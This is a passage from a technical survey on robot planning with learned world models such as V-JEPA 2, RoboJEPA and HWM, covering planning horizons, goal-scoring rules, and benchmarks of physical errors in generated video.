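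The limit keeps the planner from choosing a 30 cm jump, whatever the goal is. For a system meant to accept any goal image, this is better than correcting the model's errors one goal at a time. The limit also makes reaching a distant goal slower, because the arm needs more steps and each takes 16 seconds.

The limit is a crude guard, though, because it treats all short movements as familiar, including those that bring the gripper into contact with an object unlike anything in DROID. A planner that looks several actions ahead could also combine permitted movements into an unfamiliar sequence, as it could with the check that Ebert and colleagues used in visual foresight. Assran and colleagues report no trials without the limit, so their results don't show how many failures it prevented.

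The one-step horizon probably helped as well, since the search has only seven numbers to adjust and errors can't build up.

### V-JEPA 2.1

Meta's next version, *V-JEPA 2.1*, improved the encoder. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that the old encodings contained only patchy information about where things were in a picture. They traced this to the pretraining loss, which counts only the hidden parts of a clip, so the encodings of visible parts can hold general information about the whole scene instead of describing what is in each part.

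V-JEPA 2.1 also applies the loss to the visible parts, with more weight on those near a hidden part, and to several layers inside the encoder. Its largest encoder has 2 billion parameters, and the training data include 142 million images. When a linear layer was used to estimate distances from the camera from the encodings, the error on a standard set of indoor scenes fell from 0.642 to 0.307. Depth matters for a robot with one camera because a gripper that seems to be at the cup may be well in front of it.

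For the robot tests, Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained a predictor of the same design on DROID and reused the earlier task files for a cup. Each figure again comes from ten trials.

| Model | Search | Time per action | Reach | Grasp | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 800 samples, 10 rounds, 1 step ahead | 3 seconds | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 800 samples, 10 rounds, 1 step ahead | 3 seconds | 100% | 70% | 80% |
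| V-JEPA 2.1 | 300 samples, 15 rounds, 8 steps ahead | 14 seconds | 100% | 80% | 80% |

(The times are shorter than the 16 seconds above because this search ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU.)

The paper's abstract reports a 20% improvement in grasping, which is two more successful grasps in ten trials. One came with the new encoder at the same settings and the other when the planner looked further ahead, so neither is firm evidence by itself. Looking further ahead made the robot do worse with the old encoder but seemed to help with the new one. Better encodings may therefore allow longer plans, although ten attempts to grasp a cup are too few to prove it.

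In the remaining failures, the gripper closed before reaching the object, or opened slightly while carrying it and dropped it. These movements are well within the 13 cm limit. They also barely change the image, so the planner may score opening the gripper too early almost as well as keeping it shut.

The new encodings also sped up navigation planning. Given a picture of a destination, a planner using them took 10.6 seconds to compare 480 possible two-second routes, while an earlier system that used encodings designed for image generation took 103.2 seconds. Judged against recorded routes, the planned routes were about as accurate as the earlier system's. No robot drove the planned routes in this test.

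V-JEPA 2.1 did much worse in a simulator. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that its overall success rate on robot-arm tasks with visual goals was 35.2%, with 20% on rotating an object and 0% on placing one. Replacing only the predictor raised the overall rate to 58.3%, so much of the problem was in how the model predicted the effects of actions. The paper's own system, which divides the scene into separate objects, reached 86.1%. The predictors were trained on DROID's real recordings, so the switch to simulated images may explain part of the difference from Meta's laboratory results.

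### A single goal image

RoboJEPA, from October 2026, drops the subgoals and gives the planner one image of the final state. Zholus and colleagues kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of actions from 12 kinds of robot. They used two cameras, one beside the arm and one on its wrist. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model took a few seconds on multiple GPUs.

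They also tested two vision-language-action policies from the π family, which received the goal as text.

| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | one image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | one image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at pick-and-place 65% to 80% of the time with its three images, while a much larger model with much more robot data succeeded only 27% of the time without subgoals. This suggests that the subgoals helped a lot, but the gap doesn't measure how much, because the robots' surroundings and the test conditions also differed.

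The policies, by contrast, did best on pick-and-place, the planner's hardest task, and poorly on grasping and lifting, which are parts of it. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because DROID consists mostly of pick-and-place and rarely includes instructions with verbs such as "lift". A planner needs only a model that predicts the movements involved, even if the goal was never described in training, and lifting an object is part of nearly every pick-and-place recording. This is some of the best evidence so far that planning makes it easier to change the goal. But for a common goal, π0.5's rate of 53% is about twice the planner's, and a sentence is easier to supply than a staged photograph.

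Larger models also made fewer of the gripper errors seen with V-JEPA 2.1. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

Pushing an object in simulation took more training than any other skill tested. The arm begins and ends in the same pose, so the goal image differs from the starting image only in where the object is. The planner has to move the arm away from its goal pose, push the object, and bring the arm back, and the model has to predict that the object will move. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times what simple reaching required. A trial counted as a success if the object moved toward its target, even if it didn't get there.

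## How far ahead these models can plan

When V-JEPA 2-AC moved cups and boxes, people supplied the intermediate steps, so its planner never had to work toward a distant goal. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how distant a goal can be before a planner starts to choose bad actions. They trained small predictors on five frozen vision encoders, including those of V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, and tested them on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or turning a dial. Each task has a scripted expert that almost always succeeds, so the researchers could compare the planner's choices with a good action at every moment.

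### Ranking an expert's actions

The test has four steps:

1. Stop the expert partway through a task. Take its next five control steps (each is two commands to the arm) and 100 random sequences of the same length.
2. Use the world model to predict the K states that follow from each sequence. K is the rollout horizon, normally five.
3. Take as the target the scene that the expert reached L steps later.
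4. Score each sequence by how close its predicted states come to the target, and count the random sequences that beat the expert's.

The score, where lower is better, is

score(a) = min over k = 1…K of [1 − cos(ẑ₍t+k₎(a), z₍t+L₎)]

Here ẑ₍t+k₎ is a predicted encoding, z₍t+L₎ is the encoding of the target, and cos equals 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. If seven of the 100 random sequences score lower than the expert's, the expert's percentile is 7. Random guessing would give an average percentile of 50. The plannable range is the largest tested L with an average percentile of 10 or less.

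With five-step rollouts, the range was five or ten steps, depending on the encoder. The experts took 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks, so a planner given only a picture of the finished task starts well outside that range. On BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of a real robot arm, the range was between zero and five recorded frames. V-JEPA 2-AC, as Meta released it, favoured the recorded actions for targets one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten, though it was trained on data from a different robot.

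A larger predictor didn't extend the planning range. The largest had 305 million parameters, 81 times as many as the smallest, and predicted more accurately, but its range was still ten steps. With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, training the predictor on its own outputs for five steps instead of one doubled the range from five steps to ten. Training it for twenty steps didn't increase the range further.

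Longer rollouts at planning time extended the range. The table gives the expert's percentile on four door and drawer tasks with the same encoder.

| Steps the model predicts | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the rollout reaches the target, the expert's actions beat every random sequence even at 20 steps, but random sequences are easy to beat. Against altered copies of the expert's actions, the expert's percentile at 20 steps was 12, and with smaller alterations it was 25. A long rollout is thus more useful for finding a roughly correct plan than for choosing between similar ones, as CEM must in its last rounds.

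### The same failure with perfect predictions

Prediction errors build up over a rollout. To test whether this explains why planning fails for distant targets, Alrasheed and colleagues removed the errors. Their planner tried each candidate in the Meta-World simulator itself, so every prediction was exact, and then restored the simulator to its earlier state. The target was always a state from an expert's demonstration, either five or twenty steps beyond the point the arm had reached. The planner looked five steps ahead in both cases.

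A planner with no prediction error succeeded in 92% of episodes with the near targets and 41% with the far ones. A planner using the learned model succeeded in 76% and 40%. The two planners measured distance differently, so the gaps between them don't precisely measure the effect of prediction error. The first planner's drop from 92% to 41% comes from using distance to measure progress when the target is beyond the end of the rollout.

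Suppose a robot stands 1 m from a wall, and its goal is 1 m beyond the wall, directly opposite. The only door is 3 m along the wall. The planner looks about 1 m ahead and compares two moves:

| Move | Straight-line distance left | Route left, through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m straight at the wall | 1.1 m | 6.2 m |
| 1 m toward the door | 1.9 m | 5.3 m |

The planner sends the robot to the wall. From there, every step toward the door increases the distance to the goal, so the robot stays where it is. A better world model wouldn't change these distances. A rollout long enough to cover the whole 6.3 m route would solve the problem, because a plan through the door would end at the goal. A score that measured the length of the remaining route would also solve it.

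Robot arms also need detours, for example to line up the gripper before a grasp. In Meta-World, though, the distance to the target falls almost steadily along the expert's path. The main problem there seems to be that the candidates all score about the same. On one task, the best candidate scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3% below it at twenty steps. On a drawer-closing task, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's at twenty steps.

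Alrasheed and colleagues extended the rollout from five steps to twenty on eight tasks, long enough to reach the target. Success rose from 4% to 55% with the simulator, which serves as a perfect model, and from 17% to 37% with the learned model. The learned model had done better than the simulator with the five-step rollout, presumably because distance between encodings was a slightly better guide than distance between coordinates.

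### Completing whole tasks

In the ranking test, the expert has already brought the arm to a sensible position, but a planner controlling the arm has to reach one by itself. Alrasheed and colleagues tested such a planner with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder on sixteen tasks, with 20 episodes of each.

| Target | Steps predicted | Camera images used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the finished task | 5 | first one only | 23% |
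| Picture of the finished task | 5 | one per step | 30% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | first one only | 36% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30, with fewer candidates | one per step | 47% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | one per step | 52% |
| Expert's state five steps ahead | 5 | one per step | 76% |

Model predictive control (MPC), which replans from a new image after every step, raised success only from 23% to 30%, because the planner was still comparing a short rollout with an image of a distant goal. Planning 30 steps ahead raised it to 47%, even though, to keep computation the same, the planner tried 17 candidates per round instead of 100.

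Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert that had already solved the same episode, and a user with a new goal has no such expert. The goal pictures also came from the same episode. When they came from another run, where objects could be in different places, MPC succeeded 25% of the time with five-step rollouts and 32% with thirty-step rollouts.

The subgoals alone weren't enough. In a smaller comparison, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

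Alrasheed and colleagues also used the world model to choose among a policy's proposals. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action policy, on Meta-World and had it propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model predicted five steps of each sequence, and the robot began executing the one whose predicted result came closest to the expert's subgoal. This raised the success rate from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On seven tasks with room for improvement, using the world model achieved 82% of the gain from scoring the proposals with the real simulator.

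Yuan and colleagues had found almost no gain from choosing among Cosmos Policy's predicted futures. A likely reason for the difference is that they scored progress without a reference, while here an expert's demonstration showed what the scene should look like five steps later.

The method also depends on the policy proposing useful actions. On close variants of the training tasks, selecting among the policy's proposals raised success from 25% to 49%. A planner that searched for its own actions with the same kind of subgoals reached 99%, so the policy's proposals limited success on those tasks. On tasks with new objects or movements, selection raised success only from 2.5% to 6%.

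### Counting steps instead of distance

A better score could let a planner reach distant goals without longer rollouts. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested this in TwoRoom, a simple simulation of an agent moving around two rooms connected by a door. The world model was a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small latent model whose encoder and predictor are trained together. Its planner looked 25 steps ahead and reached 94% of goals 25 steps away, but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

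Singh left the model unchanged and compared three scoring rules:

- **Distance between encodings.** This is the usual rule, the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's.
- **Distance between positions.** A linear formula, fitted to 350 examples, reads the agent's coordinates from an encoding. The score is the straight-line distance between the predicted coordinates and the goal's.
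- **Number of steps.** A small network learns from recordings to predict how many steps separate two frames, and its prediction is the score.

| Scoring rule | Correlation with true distance | Cost across the wall, relative to the same distance within a room | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between encodings | 0.44 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
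| Number of steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The second rule measures distance almost perfectly, but planning with the third reached more goals. Singh attributes this to the third rule accounting for the wall. For two points a given distance apart, it predicts 24% more steps if the wall is between them, while the other rules give about the same value either way. The second and third rules differ by only five goals out of 50, which could be chance, but both are clearly better than the first.

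Distance between encodings fails here because it stops rising once the agent is about 80 units from the goal, and beyond 120 units it falls slightly. The planner can therefore improve its score by moving the agent away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended up farther from the goal than it started.

The encodings do contain the agent's position. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that differences in position account for only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance between TwoRoom encodings. When they scored plans using only the part of the encoding that represents position, the success rate rose from 1.7% to 90.8%.

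Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain why distance becomes uninformative for distant goals. They write the average squared distance between a state and a goal k steps later as

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k)

B depends on how the states and the goals vary separately, and q depends on how they vary together. Moments close together in time have much in common, so q is large and the distance is small. As the gap grows, q levels off, and so does the distance. In a simulated maze, Yu and Ye compared pairs of states that were one planning step apart and about 100 simulator steps from the goal. The nearer state's encoding was closer to the goal's in 50% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

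Their remedy is a small network that learns a new distance d from sets of three moments in a recording: a starting state, a near one soon after it, and a far one later still. Training minimises

loss = max(0, m + d(start, near) − d(start, far))

which is zero once the far state is at least m farther away than the near one. The network picked the nearer state in the maze 62% of the time. Across four simulated tasks, it raised average success from 33% to 63% without any change to the world model.

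A learned score can still penalise a necessary detour if the planner applies it too early. On a task where an arm picks up a cube, Yu and Ye's planner succeeded 63% of the time when it scored only the final predicted state, but 4% when it averaged the score over every predicted state, probably because the arm has to prepare its grasp while the cube is still far from its goal.

Li and colleagues trained a similar score and raised success on TwoRoom from 7.0% to 96.7%. In another test, success was 100% when the training recordings often showed the agent using the doorway and 0% when they rarely did. A user can still supply any goal image, but such scores are reliable only for routes like those in the recordings.

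The score also has to work on predicted states, not just recorded ones. Singh repeated the experiment with the original LeWorldModel weights, whose predictions were less accurate. The planner reached 14% of distant goals with the usual rule, 34% with the step-counting rule retrained to handle predicted states, and 70% with the position rule.

The evidence for robot manipulation is mixed. Yu and Ye raised success on their cube task from 32% to 63%, but Li and colleagues raised it only from 7% to 11% on theirs. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried learned scores in Meta-World and found them no better than cosine distance.

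Yu and Ye's distance is also the same in both directions, though knocking over a tower takes fewer steps than building one. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains a score that depends on the direction and on how many steps the planner has left.

### A second model that predicts waypoints

A planner could also produce its own subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system called HWM that does this with a second world model, which predicts further ahead in larger steps.

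The second model learns from clips of up to four seconds taken from robot recordings. Each clip's first frame, last frame and a random frame in between are its waypoints. An encoder compresses all the robot's commands between two waypoints into four numbers, called a macro-action. The model learns to predict the encoding of the next waypoint from the current one and the macro-action.

On the robot, each decision takes four steps. Here z is the encoding of the current scene, F₂ the new model and F₁ an ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC model:

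1. CEM searches for two macro-actions, l₁ and l₂, that minimise ‖F₂(l₁, l₂; z) − z₍goal₎‖₁.
2. The state that F₂ predicts after l₁ becomes the subgoal, z₍sub₎.
3. A second search finds two ordinary actions that minimise ‖F₁(a₁, a₂; z) − z₍sub₎‖₁.
4. The arm executes a₁, the camera takes a new picture, and both searches start again.

Only the state after the second macro-action has to resemble the goal image. If the goal is a cup on a plate, the first macro-action can move the gripper away from the plate to fetch the cup without penalty, as long as the second brings the cup to the plate. The search over ordinary actions then looks for a way to get the gripper to the cup, without comparing anything to the goal image.

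The larger steps also reduce the build-up of errors. To predict two seconds ahead, the ordinary model may need 16 steps, while the new one needs one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the new one beyond about 1.5 seconds.

A search over macro-actions could choose four numbers that don't correspond to any real movement. HWM therefore limits each number to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its values in training, much as V-JEPA 2-AC limits the size of each movement. Both limits can still allow combinations unlike those seen in training.

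### Replacing the human subgoals

The researchers tested HWM on a real Franka arm with a single image of the finished task. For comparison, they prepared an extra image by hand for each pick-and-place task, showing the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object.

| System | What the user supplies | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | final image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
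| HWM | final image | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | final image and grasp image | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| HWM | final image and grasp image | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| π0.5 | text | 68% | 36% | not tested |

(The π0.5 policy has no drawer result because the robot destroyed the drawer during an earlier test of Octo.)

For these tasks, HWM removes most of the need for human subgoals. The ordinary model could already predict the movements well enough to succeed 80% of the time when given one extra image, and HWM did nearly as well without it. The percentages are less precise than they would be with 50 independent trials per object, because the trials covered only ten arrangements, each repeated five times, and repeats of the same arrangement almost always had the same result. On the cup task, HWM nearly always succeeded in seven arrangements and nearly always failed in the other three.

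The user still has to supply a picture of the finished scene and the gripper's final position. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) aims to replace the goal image with a model that predicts the next subgoal from the current state. This is convenient for a familiar task, but the goal then presumably depends on what the subgoal model has learned, so changing the goal may require new training.

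Pick-and-place needs only one intermediate step. The evidence for longer tasks comes from simulation. On Push-T, HWM raised success from 55% to 78% for goals 50 steps away and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. A single-level model with slightly more parameters than HWM's two models combined reached only 35% and 15%, so the improvement didn't come from having more parameters.

In an independent reimplementation, *vjepa2-hwm*, the second model also predicted distant states better than the ordinary model did, but this did not improve control. In a reaching task with a simulated arm, planning succeeded in none of 20 attempts either with or without the predicted subgoals. In an offline test, subgoals from real recordings worked no better than the predicted ones. The remaining problem appeared to be the lower planner, which must reach each subgoal by searching over ordinary actions. Its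 search produced almost no movement at the start of an attempt.

HWM uses the same encodings for both models. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own encodings and trains higher levels to predict over longer periods. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the higher encodings keep the robot's position but lose most of the detail of its legs. This helps when the goal is a location, because the planner doesn't have to match the exact pose in the goal picture. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three. HWM's design, with shared encodings, reached a little over half the three-level rate.

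More levels aren't always better. On Push-T, success fell from 45% with two levels to 17% with three and under 1% with four, probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data. Averaged over the four simulated tasks, a single-level model using Yu and Ye's learned distance succeeded 63% of the time, about the same as three-level H-JEPA at 62%. Neither method has controlled a real robot yet.

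## Physical errors in generated video

Improving the score doesn't fix a planner whose model predicts the wrong outcome. Many of these errors are visible in a video world model's output, and researchers have catalogued them in detail, mostly from clips generated from a prompt or a starting image. Few of the catalogues come from planning. An error affects planning only if it changes which action looks best, so a flickering texture may be harmless while one misplaced block ruins a plan.

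### What the errors would do to a planner

Objects can appear from nowhere in generated video. When Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, asked the generator Wan 2.2 for a rubber duck sitting still on a table, a hand appeared and interacted with the duck. A clip of falling balls in *Principia* (2026) gains a third ball. If such a hand pushed the duck to its goal, a planner would attribute the success to whichever action it was evaluating. An object that jumps to its goal has the same effect, which is why Video Language Planning discards clips with sudden progress. Objects can also change while out of view, as they do when a Genie world drifts. A blocked route looks open if the obstacle vanishes, and a good plan can look like a failure if the target does.

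Solid objects also pass through each other. In a maze from *VGI-Bench* (2026), generated cars leave their tracks and cross the walls. A planner that ranks clips by route length would favor such a clip, because crossing walls shortens the route. *WorldModelBench* (2025) includes impenetrability among the five laws it checks, partly because video models of the time often broke it. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) argues that this failure causes others, since a model that lets objects overlap can't produce a correct collision or show which objects fall when their support is removed. For a robot arm, these errors affect pushing, grasping and stacking.

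Wrong motion after contact is harder to notice. In *Principia*'s spring test, two generated blocks travel similar distances despite having different masses. In a *VGI-Bench* clip, a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid stays put. A planner that relied on such predictions might push a heavy block as gently as a light one. Replanning can fix the error if the block stops short, but not if an object has already slid off the table.

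*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in unfamiliar environments, video models may ignore the action controls and fall back on what was common in their training data. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured a related failure in *PhysWeep*. They requested videos of a thrown ball from CogVideoX, an open video generator, with gravity set to values between 5 and 15 metres per second squared, then calculated the gravity from the ball's path. The calculated gravity changed with the random seed, which determines the generator's starting noise, but hardly changed with the requested value. DynamiCrafter, another generator, made bounces almost perfectly elastic whatever bounciness they requested, although only a quarter of its clips showed motion clear enough to measure.

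A planner that used a different seed for each candidate action could choose an action just because its seed happened to produce a favorable video. If it used the same seed for every action, the videos might all look alike. Khanbayov and Kurban controlled the generators with text or opening frames rather than robot commands, and their simple drawn scenes were unlike the generators' training videos. A model fine-tuned on robot actions may therefore do better.

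The most harmful error is a video that shows an action succeeding when it actually fails. Kim and colleagues show a sharp generated clip in which a robot arm's tip reaches its target, although the chosen action fails in the true rollout. *VGI-Bench* suggests that one cause may be strong pressure to show a goal, which can lead generators to violate physical causality to produce an image that looks like the goal. Prompting a generator with the desired result, as UniPi does, creates this pressure.

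These errors are common. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), people found physical glitches in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos from five leading models. Many of those glitches may be too small to affect a plan. In *PhyRubric* (2026), Chen, Kang and colleagues used a stricter definition of an error. They wrote a checklist for each of 245 everyday events, such as a lamp lighting up when someone turns its switch, before generating any video. A clip passed if it showed the event and had at most a minor physical flaw.

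Seedance 2.5, the best of ten models, passed only 44.2% of the time, even though every prompt stated the outcome. Google's Veo 3.1 passed 36.2% of the time, and LTX-Video, an open model with 2 billion parameters, passed 4.1% of the time. Models often avoided physical errors by not showing the event. In planning, leaving out the event would also be an error, because an action that works would appear to have no benefit.

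### Copying the nearest training case

One explanation for these errors is that video models memorize examples of motion instead of learning its laws. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this with simulated balls (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

The balls rolled at constant speed, collided, or fell in an arc. A model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. Kang and colleagues then compared the speed in the generated video with the correct speed. For rolling balls, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average error of 0.012 at speeds and sizes within the training range. That is nearly perfect, because the measurement itself has an error of 0.010 even on correct videos. Outside the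 training range, the error was 0.427.

More data didn't reliably reduce error outside the training range. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 videos, a smaller model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, but it rose to 0.358 with 3 million videos.

Two further experiments suggest that the models were copying their training videos. In one, the training videos showed balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, and the tests used slower balls. A model trained only on balls rolling to the right tended to speed up the slow balls. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the opening frames. No law of motion would cause this reversal, but copying could if a mirrored video were the closest match.

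The other experiment tested which features the models prioritised. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. Kang and colleagues repeated the test with other pairs of features and found that the models matched objects to training examples first by colour, then by size, velocity and shape.

If the training videos contain only gentle pushes, a model that copies the nearest case may underestimate how far a hard shove moves a block, as in the first section's example. Copying causes smaller errors when a new case falls between familiar ones. When Kang and colleagues left out a range of collision speeds but trained on speeds all around it, the error on the omitted speeds stayed close to the error on familiar speeds.

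Later work complicates the explanation. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether their generators returned the nearest familiar value or one default value, such as the Earth's gravity. They found neither pattern, and each seed had its own wrong value. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It finds that video models learn to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees just from predicting pixels, though brief events such as impacts probably need a stronger training signal.

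### Physics-IQ and its successors

Videos of simulated balls leave out most of what a robot would see. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 real experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes interrupts the chain. Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, giving 396 eight-second videos. In their benchmark, Physics-IQ, a model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a description of the scene, and generates the next five.

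The score compares the generated video with the real one in four ways: where anything moved, where and when it moved, how much movement there was at each place, and how much the pixels differ. The first three measure the overlap between the two videos' maps of movement, which is the area both maps cover divided by the area at least one covers. If each map covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

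Even two real recordings of the same experiment don't match exactly, so generated videos are scored relative to how well a second recording matches the first. If the two recordings had an overlap of 0.6, the model in this example would score 0.43/0.6, or 72%, on that measure. A score of 100% would mean that the generated videos match the first recordings as well as the second recordings do.

The best model in the original test scored 29.5%. Motamed and colleagues also found no relationship between how realistic a model's videos looked and its physics score. They tested only eight models, so they could have missed a moderate relationship, but realistic-looking videos were not always physically accurate.

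Rädsch and colleagues, who include two of the benchmark's creators, later found faults in it. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement or other changes that weren't part of the physical effect. They corrected these and calculated a separate score for each video:

score = ¼ [min(1, E₍real₎/E₍model₎) + Σ min(1, O₍model₎/O₍real₎)]

Here O is the overlap on each of the three movement measures and E is the squared pixel difference. "Model" means the generated video is compared with the first recording, and "real" means the second recording is compared with the first. The corrections changed the ranking of the six tested models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last, so small differences on the original benchmark may be weak evidence about physics.

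The best published scores of 2026 use this corrected version, called Physics-IQ Verified. In July, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4% for its model, LingBot-Video, the highest of the open models it compared. In September, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported 45.5% for a model trained on videos and captions chosen to show physical interactions, the highest of the 17 models it compared. The other scores below come from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), published in October.

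| Model | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, 16 billion parameters | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| Cosmos 3 Super, 64 billion parameters | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with Physical Registry | 43.6% | 49.5% |
| The same, choosing one of ten candidates | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5% | not reported |

The Physical Registry gives the video generator a JEPA model's forecast of the future, in the form of encodings. During training, the generator also learns to bring this forecast closer to the encoding of what really happened. The addition increases the model's size by only 0.45%, but lets the smaller Cosmos model outperform the larger one.

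The same paper also reports a score of 55.1%, for a model that had trained on the centre camera's recordings and was tested on the left and right cameras' recordings of the same experiments. This score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar events. The rise from 29.5% to about 50% overstates the progress since 2025, because Rädsch and colleagues changed the scoring in ways that raised the scores of five of the six models they tested.

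All these scores compare one generated video with one recording, although many experiments could have turned out differently. Li and Wang (2026) show in *What One Sample Cannot See* that this can reward bad predictions. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll 1 m left or 1 m right. A good model shows each outcome half the time. When it shows the wrong side, it is 2 m off, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A model that always shows the ball in the middle is 1 m off every time, so its average squared error is only 1, even though the ball never ends up there.

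Li and Wang found this effect in real generators. They cut CogVideoX's denoising from 50 steps to two, which blurred moving objects and made motion stop early. Its score on the original Physics-IQ still rose, from 0.301 to 0.356. They then designed a score that uses two generated videos per scene and removes the advantage of making them alike. On this score, CogVideoX fell from 0.737 to 0.607, and all five models they tested scored lower with two-step generation. Physics-IQ Verified also compares each video with a single recording, so it probably has the same weakness.

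The movement measures can reward a still picture. Li and Wang calculate that if a model's predicted movement would overlap the real movement by 0.3 at best, then to score best it should show no movement unless movement is at least 77% certain. If a push has a 30% chance of knocking over a glass, a planner needs some of the predictions to show the glass falling, but a model tuned to this score might never show it.

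### Whether better-looking video brings more success

Benchmarks such as Physics-IQ evaluate only the video itself. *World-in-World* puts the video model inside an agent's planning loop and measures how often the agent succeeds. The models accept different inputs, so the platform converts each proposed plan into text, a camera path or low-level actions.

Three of the four tasks involve moving through simulated buildings. In the recognition task, the agent must identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. The generated views help it decide where to go and what the object is. In the navigation task, it must reach the place shown in a goal image. In the question-answering task, it explores a building to answer a question about it. The best video model raised its answer score only from 45.7 to 48.6. The table gives success rates in recognition and navigation for agents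 that use a vision-language model to propose plans. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the video models on sequences of actions and resulting views, recorded in buildings not used in the tests.

| Video model | Parameters | Recognition: as released | Recognition: fine-tuned | Navigation: as released | Navigation: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3% | – | 35.4% | – |
| SVD | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 61.0% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
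| Wan2.2, small | 5 billion | 55.4% | 56.3% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Wan2.1 | 14 billion | 58.3% | 62.6% | 38.2% | 45.1% |
| Wan2.2, large | 14 billion active | 59.5% | 62.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |

Every video model in the table helped with recognition and navigation, but better-looking video didn't reliably bring more success. Zhang and colleagues rated the videos with two programs trained to predict human preferences, and found that highly rated models could still be poor aids to planning. Success in the recognition task was more closely related to control, which is how well the predicted view matched what the agent would see after the action. Hou and colleagues describe a later benchmark, WorldArena, that also shows a gap between realism and usefulness.

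Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding more action data helps more than using a better pretrained generator. As the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 400 to 80,000, recognition success rose from 60.3% to 63.3% for Wan2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% for SVD. The large version of Wan2.2 was pretrained on much more web video than Wan2.1, but the two did about equally well after fine-tuning on 40,000 examples. The fine-tuned SVD also did better at recognition than either of the 14-billion-parameter models as released.

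That last comparison isn't quite fair because the fine-tuned models received a panorama, while the released ones received an ordinary front view. With only the front view, the fine-tuned SVD succeeded in 57.9% of recognition episodes, practically the same as before fine-tuning, and did slightly worse at navigation. Wan2.1 kept its gains with the front view, reaching 62.3% in recognition and 48.6% in navigation. The evidence that action data helps is therefore good for the larger model but weak for the smaller one. The best recognition result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator with no fine-tuning, so a better generator can still outperform fine-tuned ones.

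On robot manipulation, the video models helped much less. The agent succeeded in 44.5% of episodes without a video model, and none of the models as released improved on that. The fine-tuned SVD reached 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view. But when a weaker policy proposed the actions, the fine-tuned SVD raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. A video model with many physical errors may be accurate enough to filter out a poor policy's worst proposals but not to improve on a good policy.

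### The case for scale

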